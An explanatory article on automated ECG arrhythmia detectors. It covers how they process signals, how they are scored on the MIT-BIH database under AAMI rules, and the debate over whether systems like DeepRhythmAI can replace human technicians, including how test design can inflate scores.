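# Automated ECG detectors: benchmark accuracy and clinical reliability

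## How ECG detectors work and how they are scored

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the skin. Automated ECG detectors are programs that read this signal and flag abnormal beats, abnormal rhythms (arrhythmias) or stretches too noisy to read. They run in hospital bedside monitors, in adhesive patches that patients wear at home, and in consumer watches. The job is automated mainly because there are far more beats than nurses or technicians could check by eye. Moody, in *Evaluating ECG Analyzers*, a guide to testing such software, gives a figure of about 100,000 beats per patient per day.

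Many automated ECG detectors score above 95% on standard test recordings. But most arrhythmia alarms in intensive care are false, and scores often drop when a detector is used on new patients or with new equipment. Specialists disagree about how to interpret these results. Some think the best detectors can already replace the first human reader of a recording. Others think test designs inflate the scores, or that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. To follow this disagreement, readers need to know what a detector does with a signal and how researchers arrive at a figure like "97% accurate".

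### What the trace shows

Heart muscle contracts when an electrical wave passes through it, and that wave produces small voltage differences on the skin, around a thousandth of a volt. Cardiologists call the view of these differences from one arrangement of electrodes a lead. A full hospital ECG has twelve leads, a bedside monitor usually shows a few, and a watch records one. The same beat can look large in one lead and nearly flat in another, so a single-lead detector sometimes receives only a faint signal.

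A normal beat starts with the P wave, a low, rounded bump produced as the upper chambers (the atria) activate. After a short pause, the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate and produce the QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike. The T wave, a broader bump, follows while the ventricles recover. *ECG-LDC* (Tran, Tran and Do, 2026) gives a typical QRS width of 74 to 114 milliseconds (ms). The tip of the spike is the R peak, and the time from one R peak to the next, the RR interval, is normally 0.6 to 1 second, or 60 to 100 beats a minute. Much of a detector's work is measuring the shape of the QRS complex and the RR interval, because the spike is by far the easiest feature to find, whereas the P wave is small and easily lost in noise.

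In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria quiver instead of contracting together. The P waves disappear, often leaving a fine uneven ripple. The QRS complexes usually keep their normal shape but arrive at irregular intervals with no repeating pattern. AF matters mainly because it raises the risk of stroke.

Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles. The impulse spreads through ordinary muscle instead of the heart's fast conducting fibres, so each QRS complex is wide and oddly shaped. Doctors usually require at least three of these complexes in a row, at more than 100 a minute, to call the rhythm VT. VT can kill if it persists. It can also break down into ventricular fibrillation, which appears on the ECG as a chaotic wave with no recognisable QRS complexes.

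Asystole is the absence of ventricular activity, and the trace is nearly flat. In heart block, impulses from the atria reach the ventricles late or not at all. Mild block lengthens the gap between the P wave and the QRS complex. In more serious forms, some P waves have no QRS complex after them. In complete block, the P waves and QRS complexes occur at independent rates, and the ventricles usually beat much more slowly than the atria.

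Artefact is any disturbance in the recording that does not come from the heart. Tense muscles add rapid, irregular noise, breathing makes the baseline drift up and down, and a knocked electrode causes sudden jumps. Some artefact closely resembles disease. Rhythmic arm movement, such as brushing teeth, can look like VT, and a detached electrode can give the same flat line as asystole.

### From signal to alarm

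Products differ, but the classic detector works in a fixed order, starting with a filter. *ArrythML* (Nagarajan and Polachan, 2026) describes a detector for a cheap wearable chip. Its filter keeps frequencies between 0.5 and 50 hertz, which suppresses baseline drift and high-frequency noise. No filter can remove all artefact, because some of it occupies the same frequencies as the heartbeat.

The detector next checks signal quality. If the signal is too poor, the detector can suspend its analysis until the signal improves, which engineers call shutdown. This avoids false alarms, but the detector misses whatever the heart does in the meantime. Moody's scoring software therefore counts beats missed during shutdown separately from other missed beats.

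The detector then finds each beat. The best-known method is the Pan–Tompkins algorithm, which Tran and colleagues use. A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies where the QRS complex is strongest. A derivative filter measures the signal's slope, which is steeper in the QRS complex than in the P and T waves. Squaring the result makes every value positive and exaggerates the steep parts. A moving window then adds up the most recent values, which turns each QRS complex into a single hump. The program marks a beat where the hump crosses a threshold, which it adjusts as the signal gets stronger or weaker.

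After locating the beats, the detector classifies them by shape and timing. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, reduce each beat to 138 bits. These encode the RR intervals around the beat, whether the heart rate exceeds 100 beats a minute, how far the signal dips on either side of the R peak, and similar measurements.

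To identify a rhythm, the detector next analyzes sequences of beats. A fast run of ventricular beats suggests VT, RR intervals that vary without any pattern suggest AF, and a long gap suggests a pause or asystole. The rules are often simple numerical thresholds. For example, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2012) gives a rate under 50 beats a minute for 15 seconds as one definition of an abnormally slow episode, but lets manufacturers or users set their own.

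Finally, the detector flags the episode. A patch may store it for a technician to review a week later, whereas a bedside monitor sounds an alarm within seconds. The designer has to choose how long a rhythm must last before the alarm sounds. Waiting slightly longer gives brief artefact time to pass without triggering the alarm, but it also delays help for a patient with real VT.

Errors made early in this chain carry forward. A missed QRS complex looks like a pause, and a detector that mistakes T waves for beats will report double the true heart rate. Published tests do not always cover the whole chain. Mommen and colleagues took the position of every beat from the human labels instead of running a beat finder, so their results apply to beat classification given perfect beat finding. Moody regarded beat finding in clean signals as largely solved, which makes this shortcut reasonable for quiet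 recordings but much less so for noisy ones. Some newer systems are deep neural networks, with up to millions of parameters, that learn directly from the raw waveform instead of using hand-designed measurements.

### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Most beat classifiers learn from thousands of beats labelled by cardiologists. An optimisation procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as often as possible, and the program then assigns each new beat to the class that fits best. Tran and colleagues' classifier uses 61 samples of signal around each R peak and five timing measurements. It reached 97.18% accuracy on a randomly chosen 30% of the beats, but a random split can put beats from one patient in both the training and test sets, which tends to raise the score. A classifier of this kind can only choose among the classes it has learned, and it needs many examples of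 each, but dangerous arrhythmias often have few.

An anomaly detector gets around this by learning only what normal signal looks like. Nagarajan and Polachan use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They cut the ECG from one R peak to the next, stretch or shrink each piece to 300 samples, squeeze those 300 numbers down to 32, and expand them back to 300. Because training uses normal pieces only, the network gets good at rebuilding normal beats and should do badly on anything else. If x₁ … x₃₀₀ are the original samples and y₁ … y₃₀₀ the rebuilt ones, the reconstruction error is

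E = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₃₀₀ − y₃₀₀|) / 300

The paper gives the error as an absolute difference in one place and a squared difference in another. Squaring puts more weight on a single large mismatch, but the principle is the same. To set the threshold, Nagarajan and Polachan compute the error for every normal training piece, take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of those errors, and flag any new piece for which

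E > θ, where θ = μ + σ

This threshold is quite low. If the errors on normal beats followed a bell curve, about 16% of normal beats would lie above it, which would mean about 16,000 false flags a day at 100,000 beats a day. In the test on the wearable chip, which used over 95,000 pieces of ECG, the detector caught 85% of the abnormal beats, but only 55% of its flags were correct.

Recording 122 contains 2,476 normal beats and no ventricular ones, yet the detector raised 1,740 false flags, perhaps because the patient has unusually tall P waves. In recording 124, it caught 202 abnormal beats and missed 1,432. Nearly all the beats in that recording show right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right ventricle, and they look much like normal beats in the lead the detector used. When Nagarajan and Polachan dropped problem recordings and ambiguous beats from the test,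 the share of flags that were correct rose to 75%. This helps explain the detector's errors, but a wearable device cannot exclude difficult patients.

Anomaly detectors can flag a pattern nobody thought to label. But the flag means only that the beat differs from the normal beats in the training set, and someone still has to work out whether the difference matters.

### The MIT-BIH recordings and the five beat classes

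The figures above all come from the same set of recordings, as do a large share of the published scores in this field. *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) describes 48 recordings of about half an hour each, from 47 people, with two ECG signals per recording and roughly 110,000 labelled beats in total. The developers took these excerpts from about 4,000 day-long recordings that Boston's Beth Israel Hospital made between 1975 and 1979. They picked 23 at random to represent the signals a detector would process in routine use, and chose the other 25 for their uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias.

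The labelling was careful. According to PhysioNet, the free online archive that hosts the database, a simple program first marked every beat it found as normal. Two cardiologists then worked separately on paper charts, adding missed beats, deleting false ones and correcting the labels, and the team settled disagreements by consensus. By 2010 users had found only 23 errors in about 109,000 beat labels, apart from one recording in which every left bundle branch block beat was originally labelled as normal. The rhythm labels have changed more. In 2005, for instance, PhysioNet relabelled all or part of many AF episodes in one recording as atrial flutter, a related but more regular rhythm.

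The database became the standard largely because it came first. Before its release in 1980, no set of test recordings for arrhythmia detectors was generally available, so nobody could compare two detectors on the same beats. Moody and Mark (1992) counted more than 500 sites using it, and since 2005 anyone has been able to download all of it for free. Formal testing standards also require it. However, it is a small sample of people from one hospital, recorded on tape about half a century ago. The developers also selected half of the recordings for their rare arrhythmias, so Moody and Mark warn against using the totals to estimate how common each arrhythmia is.

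PhysioNet's labels distinguish many kinds of beat. For scoring, researchers usually merge them into five classes from *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (1998), a US standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) that engineers call EC57. The counts below are from Mommen and colleagues and cover 44 recordings, because researchers usually leave out the four from patients with pacemakers.

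| Class | What it contains | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| N | Normal beats and bundle branch block beats | 89,474 |
| S | Early or escape beats that start above the ventricles (supraventricular) | 3,018 |
| V | Early or escape beats that start in the ventricles | 6,986 |
| F | Fusions of a ventricular and a normal beat | 801 |
| Q | Paced beats and beats that nobody could classify | 15 |

(Mommen and colleagues print the S and V totals the wrong way round. Four recordings alone contain 3,169 ventricular beats by Nagarajan and Polachan's count, so the larger total has to be V.)

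Class N ("normal") covers about 89% of the beats, including some abnormal ones. AAMI puts bundle branch block in N because the beat still starts in the usual place, but Nagarajan and Polachan count these beats as abnormal. Most of the 1,432 misses in recording 124 would therefore have been correct answers under AAMI's classes. Very few class Q beats remain once the pacemaker patients are excluded, and many researchers, including Mommen and colleagues, then ignore that class and report the other four.

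S beats are hard to identify because their QRS complex usually looks normal, while a V beat's is wide and oddly shaped. An S beat differs from a normal beat in arriving early and having a P wave of a different shape. In 1998, AAMI's committee considered automatic P-wave detection from electrodes on the skin to be beyond the state of the art, and the original database labels P waves only when no QRS complex follows, so timing is the main clue.

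### Matching a detected beat to a labelled one

A detector outputs a list of beat times, each with a class, and the human labels take the same form. Before counting errors, a tester has to decide which entries refer to the same beat. Under AAMI's rule, a detected beat matches a labelled beat if their times differ by no more than 150 ms. If a cardiologist labels a beat at 10.00 seconds, a detection at 10.12 seconds matches it, but the tester records a detection at 10.18 seconds as two errors, a missed beat and an extra detection. Because normal beats are at least 600 ms apart, the window allows for small timing differences and still rarely pairs a detection with the wrong beat.

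The international standard for wearable ECG recorders, IEC 60601-2-47 (*Medical electrical equipment*, 2012), specifies the same window and step-by-step procedure. The latest version of the US standard is AAMI's 2012 edition, reaffirmed in 2020.

The comparison fills a grid, with the human labels down the side and the detector's labels across the top. Each matched pair adds one to a cell. Missed beats and extra detections get a row and column of their own, as do beats that fall in unreadable stretches. Some of AAMI's other rules affect the result:

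- The first five minutes of each recording do not count, since many detectors need time to learn the patient's underlying rhythm.
- Nobody may intervene during the test. A person with enough patience could correct any detector's output to perfection, and the score would then measure the person.
- Stretches of ventricular fibrillation stay out of the beat comparison, because they contain no distinct beats to match.
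- When scoring V beats, a detector neither gains nor loses by labelling a fusion beat as V.
- The detector must also run on a noise stress test, in which known amounts of real recorded noise are added to clean ECGs. Moody's program alternates two noisy minutes with two clean ones, so testers can separate the effect of noise from the difficulty of the heartbeat underneath.

Testers score rhythm detection differently from beat detection. For AF and ventricular fibrillation, AAMI counts an episode as detected if the detector's episode overlaps the labelled one at all. Testers also report duration sensitivity, the share of the labelled time that the detector covered. The two measures can differ widely. In an illustrative report from AAMI, a detector finds the only episode of fibrillation, so its episode sensitivity is 100%, but it covers only 47% of the episode's duration.

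Testers can combine recordings by pooling all the beats, or by scoring each recording and averaging the scores. AAMI mostly asks for pooled figures, because a recording with only two V beats can only score 0, 50 or 100%, so a single error can swing the average. But recording 232 alone supplies 1,382 of the 3,018 S beats, so a pooled score for S depends heavily on how well the detector handles one person. AAMI also asks for the results for each recording, which are worth reading.

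AAMI sets no pass mark. Its committee described results from these databases as "uncertain indicators of performance in clinical settings", since the recordings contain too few examples of many arrhythmias and of the artefact common in hospitals. Moody adds that predicting clinical performance from these results is especially risky when a developer has used the same recordings to build the detector, even if any tuning was unintentional.

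### What the scores mean

For any one kind of event, each detector decision has four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an event that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is an event that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a non-event that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a non-event that it does not flag. The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
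|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of true events that the detector flags |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of non-events that it leaves unflagged |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flags that are true events |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | Share of unflagged cases that are free of the event |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV |
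| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | Share of all decisions that are correct |

PPV depends on both the detector and how common the event is, so the same detector has a lower PPV in patients who rarely have the event.

Specificity is hard to measure in continuous monitoring because, as AAMI points out, non-events, such as the times VT did not occur in a day, often cannot be counted. A tester can divide the day into segments and count those instead, but specificity then depends on segment length. Suppose a healthy patient's monitor gives one brief false alarm an hour, or 24 a day. Specificity is 99.7% with 10-second segments (8,640 a day) and 98.3% with one-minute segments (1,440 a day). AAMI therefore relies mainly on sensitivity and PPV, neither of which uses true negatives.

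AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to detectors that give each case a score and flag it above some threshold, as the autoencoder does with its reconstruction error. Lowering the threshold catches more events and also produces more false flags. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold, and the area beneath it has a convenient interpretation:

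AUROC = P(score of a random event > score of a random non-event) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that some threshold separates events from non-events perfectly. AUROC is useful for comparing two methods before anyone has picked a threshold. But a device on a patient uses only one threshold at a time, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that the manufacturer chose a good one.

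With several classes, overall accuracy is the share of beats on the diagonal of the grid, where the detector's label matches the cardiologists'. The following hypothetical example has 10,000 beats in roughly the proportions of the MIT-BIH recordings and assumes that the detector found every beat.

| Human label | Detector: N | Detector: S | Detector: V | Detector: F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
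| N | 8,840 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 8,920 |
| S | 200 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 300 |
| V | 30 | 5 | 660 | 5 | 700 |
| F | 35 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 80 |

The correct beats are 8,840 + 90 + 660 + 30 = 9,620, so accuracy is 96.2%. For S beats, TP is 90, FN is 210, FP is 45 and TN is 9,655. Sensitivity is 90 / 300, or 30%, so the detector misses seven in ten S beats. Specificity for S is still 99.5% and NPV is 97.9%, because S beats are so rare that leaving a beat unflagged is almost always right. PPV is 66.7%. Of the measures calculated here, only sensitivity and F1 (41.4%) make the failure obvious.

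If the detector could not recognise S beats at all, the 90 now classified correctly would move into the N column, and accuracy would fall only to 95.3%.

In the test half of the data that Mommen and colleagues used, 43,848 of the 49,487 beats in the four scored classes belong to N, so a program that called every beat normal would be 88.6% accurate. Their best accuracy, 94.41%, should be compared with that figure rather than with zero. None of the 22 test recordings were in the training set. The patients were also different, except for one man who supplied recording 201 in the training half and recording 202 in the test half.

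## The view that detectors can already replace the first human reader

When a patient wears an ECG recorder at home, a technician usually reads the recording first. The technician checks what the software has flagged, looks through the rest of the trace, corrects mistakes and picks out episodes for a report, which a physician then uses to make the diagnosis. Some researchers think a detector can now do the technician's part alone and send its findings straight to the physician, in which case no human would look at most of the signal.

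Supporters of this view point largely to the volume of data, since a two-week recording holds more than a million beats. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* that longer recordings find more arrhythmias, and that cheap devices now produce far more recordings than the available technicians can read well. Technicians have to keep many visual details in mind, often under time pressure, and get tired, whereas software analyzes the whole recording in the same way.

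Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025), in a blog post that shares the paper's title, add that missing an arrhythmia is worse than raising a false flag, because a physician can reject the flag on reading the report, while a missed arrhythmia may never come to light. They also think it matters little if a detector finds five episodes of an arrhythmia when there were seven, because the patient gets the same diagnosis and treatment. On this view, the most important measure is the number of patients whose arrhythmia is missing from the report entirely.

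### The 2019 network

*Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms* (2019) provided much of the support for the idea that software could match specialists. Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a 34-layer neural network on 91,232 30-second, single-lead recordings from more than 53,000 people who had worn a patch made by the US company iRhythm. The network classified the raw signal about every 1.3 seconds as one of ten arrhythmias, normal rhythm or noise.

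For the test, committees of three cardiologists agreed on labels for 328 recordings from other patients. Six cardiologists from outside the committee then labelled each recording on their own. Measured against the committees' labels, the network had an average F1 of 0.837, and individual cardiologists averaged 0.780.

VT was an exception. The network detected more of it than the cardiologists did (94.1% against 78.4%), but it also produced enough false positives to lower its F1 below theirs (0.681 against 0.769). Seven of the 16 recordings it wrongly called VT were debatable, because the committee had labeled them as a slower ventricular rhythm although the rate reached 100 beats a minute in places. Counting those seven as VT would raise the network's F1 to 0.82.

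Hannun and colleagues did not expect their F1 scores to carry over to ordinary patients, because they had deliberately included many rare rhythms. They also warned that running the network along a whole recording would produce a "non-trivial" number of false positives. In *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye (2026) interpret the result as showing that the network matched cardiologists under study conditions, and say that independent prospective testing remains limited.

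Human readers stayed in the workflow after 2019. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol of a screening trial, cites the 2019 figures for iRhythm's algorithm but has the company's technicians review its findings. In *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks*, Fiorina and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of reading 1,000 day-long recordings from three hospitals. Cardiologists using a neural-network platform did no worse overall than heart-rhythm specialists using a conventional one, and they found 98% of AF, compared with 91% for the specialists. But a doctor was reading the network's output, so the study provides little evidence about how the network would perform without human review.

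### The DeepRhythmAI study

Johnson and colleagues tested whether a detector could replace the first human reader, using DeepRhythmAI from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics. One of its neural networks finds the QRS complexes and the unreadable stretches, six more classify the beats, and another detects long pauses. The company trained the main parts on 1.7 million five-minute strips and then refined them on about 60,000 shorter ones. It had never run the detector on the study recordings before the test.

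Those recordings came from 14,606 patients, a random sample of people monitored in the United States for clinical reasons between 2016 and 2019. Patients wore the recorder for an average of 14 days. As part of their normal work, 167 certified technicians had already read the recordings with help from older software that compares beat shapes against templates. The researchers then ran DeepRhythmAI on the same raw signal.

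It was impractical for cardiologists to re-read all 211,010 days of ECG, so the researchers took a sample. A program searched the recordings in random order and extracted 34-second strips where DeepRhythmAI, the technician or both had marked a given arrhythmia. It took at most one strip per reader for each arrhythmia in each patient. It stopped after 500 strips for each of five critical arrhythmias and 250 for each less serious one, or when it ran out of recordings. The final sample had 5,235 strips, 2,236 of them for critical arrhythmias.

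Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, labelled the strips beat by beat, first separately and then by consensus. They did not know why the program had picked a strip or how either reader had labelled it. The sample also included normal rhythm and noise, so the panels could not assume that every strip contained an arrhythmia. According to the blog post, the labelling took more than 1,500 hours. The researchers then scaled the results up to all 14,606 patients, using the number of recordings searched for each arrhythmia.

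Johnson and colleagues counted a miss only when a reader overlooked every episode of a critical arrhythmia in a patient's recording. By that measure, DeepRhythmAI had a sensitivity of 98.6% and the technicians 80.3%. DeepRhythmAI missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients and the technicians missed 44.3, about 14 times as many. A second analysis did not count mistaking one critical arrhythmia for another as a miss, since the physician would see the episode anyway. The misses then fell to 2.3 and 39.4 per 1,000 patients, a ratio of 17.

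The gap was wider in longer recordings. Technicians missed about 8 times as many diagnoses as DeepRhythmAI did in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times as many in recordings of eight days or more. The margins of error overlap, but the trend fits the argument about volume.

DeepRhythmAI raised 12 false flags per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 5 for the technicians. This is roughly one false flag in every six two-week recordings, compared with one in every 14. These figures also come from the less strict analysis. The table uses the stricter scoring, which counts the wrong name for a critical arrhythmia as an error. Supraventricular tachycardia (SVT) is a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles.

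| Critical arrhythmia | Sensitivity: DeepRhythmAI / technicians | PPV: DeepRhythmAI / technicians | NPV: DeepRhythmAI / technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF, 30 s or more | 99.1% / 90.5% | 82.3% / 88.9% | 99.9% / 98.6% |
| SVT, 30 s or more | 97.3% / 62.9% | 70.6% / 65.8% | 99.8% / 97.8% |
| VT, 10 s or more | 98.0% / 64.4% | 27.2% / 67.7% | 99.98% / 99.7% |
| Asystole, 3.5 s or more | 100% / 80.6% | 65.7% / 91.2% | 100% / 99.4% |
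| Complete heart block | 96.4% / 52.6% | 51.2% / 76.3% | 100% / 99.6% |
| All five | 98.6% / 80.3% | 71.3% / 82.7% | 99.9% / 99.1% |

The result is clearest for SVT, where DeepRhythmAI found far more than the technicians did with no loss of PPV. For VT, nearly three in four of its flags were wrong, partly because VT lasting that long is rare, compared with about one in three of the technicians'. On F1, the measure that made the 2019 network look better than cardiologists, DeepRhythmAI and the technicians were almost equal overall (82.7% against 81.5%), but the technicians were well ahead for VT (66.0% against 42.6%). The case for replacing technicians therefore depends on accepting that a miss is much worse than a false flag. That is reasonable when a physician checks the flags some days later, but harder to accept at a bedside, where each flag sounds an alarm.

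The type of arrhythmia the technicians missed also matters. The published percentages imply that SVT accounts for nearly half of their 44.3 misses per 1,000 patients, and VT for only two or three. SVT can need treatment but is usually much less dangerous than VT. The main paper did not report whether the missed arrhythmias were related to the reason for monitoring. *Detection of indication-relevant and incidental arrhythmias on ambulatory ECG recordings*, a follow-up abstract from the same team, addresses that question.

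### Arrhythmias that both readers missed

The panels judged critical arrhythmias only where DeepRhythmAI or a technician had flagged one, so an arrhythmia that both overlooked is not counted as a miss for either. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and correctly note that such cases would lower both sensitivities without changing which reader did better. But the claim that replacement is safe also depends on the absolute number of misses.

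Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate. An ecologist marks the fish in one catch, returns them to the lake, and sees what share of a second catch carries marks. Here the two catches are the two readers' findings. For every 100 diagnoses that at least one reader made, DeepRhythmAI made 98.6 and the technicians 80.3, so both made 78.9, DeepRhythmAI alone made 19.7 and the technicians alone made 1.4. If the two readers' errors are independent, then

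missed by both ≈ (DeepRhythmAI alone × technicians alone) / both = (19.7 × 1.4) / 78.9 ≈ 0.35

for every 100 diagnoses made. The technicians' 44.3 misses per 1,000 patients were 19.7% of all the diagnoses, which puts the total at about 225 per 1,000 patients. Both readers would then have missed about 0.8 per 1,000. That takes DeepRhythmAI's misses from 3.2 to 4.0 per 1,000 and its sensitivity from 98.6% to 98.3%, which hardly changes the picture.

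However, the errors are probably not independent. A short run of VT buried in movement noise is hard for both people and software to recognise. Hannun and colleagues found that their network tended to confuse the same pairs of rhythms as cardiologists did. Technicians also curated the data used to train DeepRhythmAI, so it may have picked up some of their blind spots. When both readers miss the same events, the formula gives too low a number, so 0.8 per 1,000 is best treated as a lower bound. Repeating the calculation separately for each arrhythmia and adding the results already gives about 1.4 per 1,000, because SVT and complete heart block were harder than AF for both readers.

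A made-up example shows how far off the estimate could be. Suppose there are 1,000 clear events and 100 obscure ones. The detector finds 99% of the clear events and 20% of the obscure ones, while the technicians find 80% and 10%. Within each group, the detector's errors are independent of the technicians'.

| | Clear events | Obscure events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 792 | 2 | 794 |
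| Found by the detector alone | 198 | 18 | 216 |
| Found by technicians alone | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 72 | 74 |

A study with the DeepRhythmAI design would find 1,026 of these events and report sensitivities of 98.4% and 78.9%, very close to the published ones. The formula would give an estimate of about four events missed by both readers. The actual number is 74, and the detector's true sensitivity is 91.8%.

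There is no evidence that the real recordings contain this many obscure events. But to rule it out, cardiologists would need to read a sample of complete recordings, or long stretches that neither reader had flagged. The 2,999 strips that the program did not pick for a critical arrhythmia total only about 28 hours. However, a patient whose arrhythmia both readers miss is no worse off without the technician, so such misses weaken the claim that DeepRhythmAI finds nearly everything more than the claim that it beats current practice.

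### What a high NPV proves

Johnson and colleagues base their conclusion about safety largely on DeepRhythmAI's NPV for critical arrhythmias, which was about 99.9%. They compare it with a standard for troponin, a blood test that doctors use to rule out a heart attack. Guidelines accept a single troponin test with an NPV of 99% and a PPV of 70%, and DeepRhythmAI meets that standard with 99.9% and 71.3%. But the technicians also meet it, with 99.1% and 82.7%, even though they missed about one diagnosis in five, so the standard is not much help in deciding whether either reader is safe.

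NPV stays high despite these misses because, as in the S-beat example, the event is rare. The published figures imply that about 70 in every 10,000 of these patients had VT lasting ten seconds or more. The technicians would find 45 of them and miss 25. They would also correctly clear about 9,910 patients without VT, so their NPV would be 9,910 / 9,935, or 99.7%. A reader who never reported VT would have an NPV of 9,930 / 10,000, or 99.3%, which is only 0.7 percentage points below a perfect reader's.

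NPV can be higher for an arrhythmia that is missed more often. The technicians found 64.4% of the VT and 90.5% of the AF, but their NPV was 99.7% for VT and 98.6% for AF. DeepRhythmAI missed 3.6% of complete heart block, yet its NPV for that arrhythmia rounds to 100%.

Physicians need to know how likely a clean report is to be wrong, and NPV measures this for the average patient in the study. That figure may not hold for a patient who has fainted and whose doctor already suspects VT. If one in ten such patients had VT, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the technicians' NPV would fall to about 96%, while DeepRhythmAI's would still be about 99.8%. This is a better argument for DeepRhythmAI than the headline NPV, but it relies on the detector's measured sensitivity, which depends on how many events both readers missed.

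### One device and one company

All the recordings came from PocketECG, a two-lead Medicalgorithmics device. Johnson and colleagues say their results do not extend to other detectors, and that DeepRhythmAI may perform differently on other signals. This matters because single-lead patches and watches are becoming more common.

The study compared DeepRhythmAI with technicians at a diagnostic testing facility who used one older program, and the paper acknowledges that different software might have changed the technicians' results. The study did not test technicians reviewing DeepRhythmAI's flags. That arrangement might keep most of the extra sensitivity and remove many of the false VT flags, but it would take up technicians' time. The technicians did have the advantage of knowing each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, information that DeepRhythmAI lacked.

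Another concern is that the panels worked on strips already marked with DeepRhythmAI's QRS positions. If it missed a small QRS complex, the panel would see an unmarked gap and might more readily agree that the heart had paused. The researchers reply that technicians may not have corrected every beat mark in routine work, and that marks from two sources could have shown the panels whose finding they were judging. The marks did not include beat types, and panel members could move them or add missing ones. Where technicians had missed an arrhythmia, the two programs' QRS positions overlapped by 98%. The panels also rejected about a third of DeepRhythmAI's asystole flags, so they were not just following its marks.

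Medicalgorithmics employees built the detector, helped design the study and wrote the program that selected the strips, and one of them carried out the analyses with Johnson. Lund University, where Johnson works, discloses that she has received consulting fees from the company. According to the paper, Johnson designed the study before receiving any fees, the analyses followed a plan set in advance, and the steering group met without company employees. These safeguards matter, but an outside group could not easily repeat the work, because the detector's code is proprietary and the company holds the data, which it offers on request to people reviewing the results. Medicalgorithmics announced the results five months before the paper came out, in *DRAI MARTINI* (2024), under the headline "Artificial Intelligence Beats Human Readers at Arrhythmia Detection".

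### Later tests of similar detectors

Two studies from 2026 tested another neural network, built by a group in Kuopio, Finland, to find AF and atrial flutter. In *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,039 routine one- or two-day recordings from the city's university hospital. It flagged all 142 recordings that contained AF or flutter and wrongly flagged 11 of the other 897, or 1.2%. Nine of those 11 contained some other arrhythmia.

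These are strong results on fairly ordinary patients, although a detector that missed nothing in 142 recordings could still have a true miss rate of about 2%. The reference labels also started from the hospital's clinical reading. Researchers checked and corrected the labelled episodes second by second, but an episode the hospital overlooked could have stayed unlabelled.

Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation*, tested the network prospectively, on new recordings from 116 emergency patients with recent AF or flutter. Each patient wore a single-lead chest strap and a conventional three-lead recorder at the same time. The network takes three leads as input and was not trained on single-lead recordings, so the researchers gave it three copies of the strap's signal. Its specificity for AF and flutter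 together was 99.6%. It still detected 96.2% of the time patients spent in AF, but only 55.8% of the time they spent in flutter, which carries its own stroke risk. Flutter's more regular timing probably explains the difference. In Sedha and colleagues' test, too, all nine recordings in which the network detected less than 90% of the AF or flutter time were of flutter.

Both teams tested a network that their own group had developed, at the hospital that had supplied part of its training data. The network detects only AF and flutter. A technician reading the same recordings would also be expected to report VT, long pauses and heart block, so even a perfect score on AF and flutter would not be enough to replace the first reader.

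## The view that test design inflates the scores

DeepRhythmAI and the 2019 network were both tested on patients whose data were not used to train them. Many published detectors have had easier tests. Researchers who study evaluation methods argue that a score reflects both the detector and the test, so "97% accurate" means little unless the reader knows which patients, recordings and scoring rules produced the figure. Several common choices in test design can raise a score without improving the detector.

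### Beats from the same patient

Two beats from one person usually look much more alike than beats from different people. The shape of the QRS complex depends on the size and angle of the heart, the build of the chest, the position of the electrodes and any chronic disease, and these change little in half an hour. A patient may contribute 2,000 beats to a database, but Ayyub, Haider and colleagues (2026) point out in *TransECG-SSL* that those beats are correlated, so they are worth far fewer than 2,000 independent examples.

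A random split can put neighbouring beats in both the training and test sets. Tran and colleagues trained their classifier on a random 70% of the MIT-BIH data and tested it on the other 30%. If such a split assigns each beat independently, 91% of test beats have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, since the chance that both neighbours are in the test set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Adjacent beats also have overlapping inputs, because one of the classifier's timing measurements is an average over 11 consecutive RR intervals, ten of which they share.

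Recognising the patient helps a model because the labels cluster by patient. Nagarajan and Polachan report that recording 232 has 1,382 early atrial beats (class S) and 397 beats with right bundle branch block (class N). A model that recognised this patient and called every beat S would be right 78% of the time. It would also find about half of all S beats in the database, without learning anything about S beats that would help with other patients.

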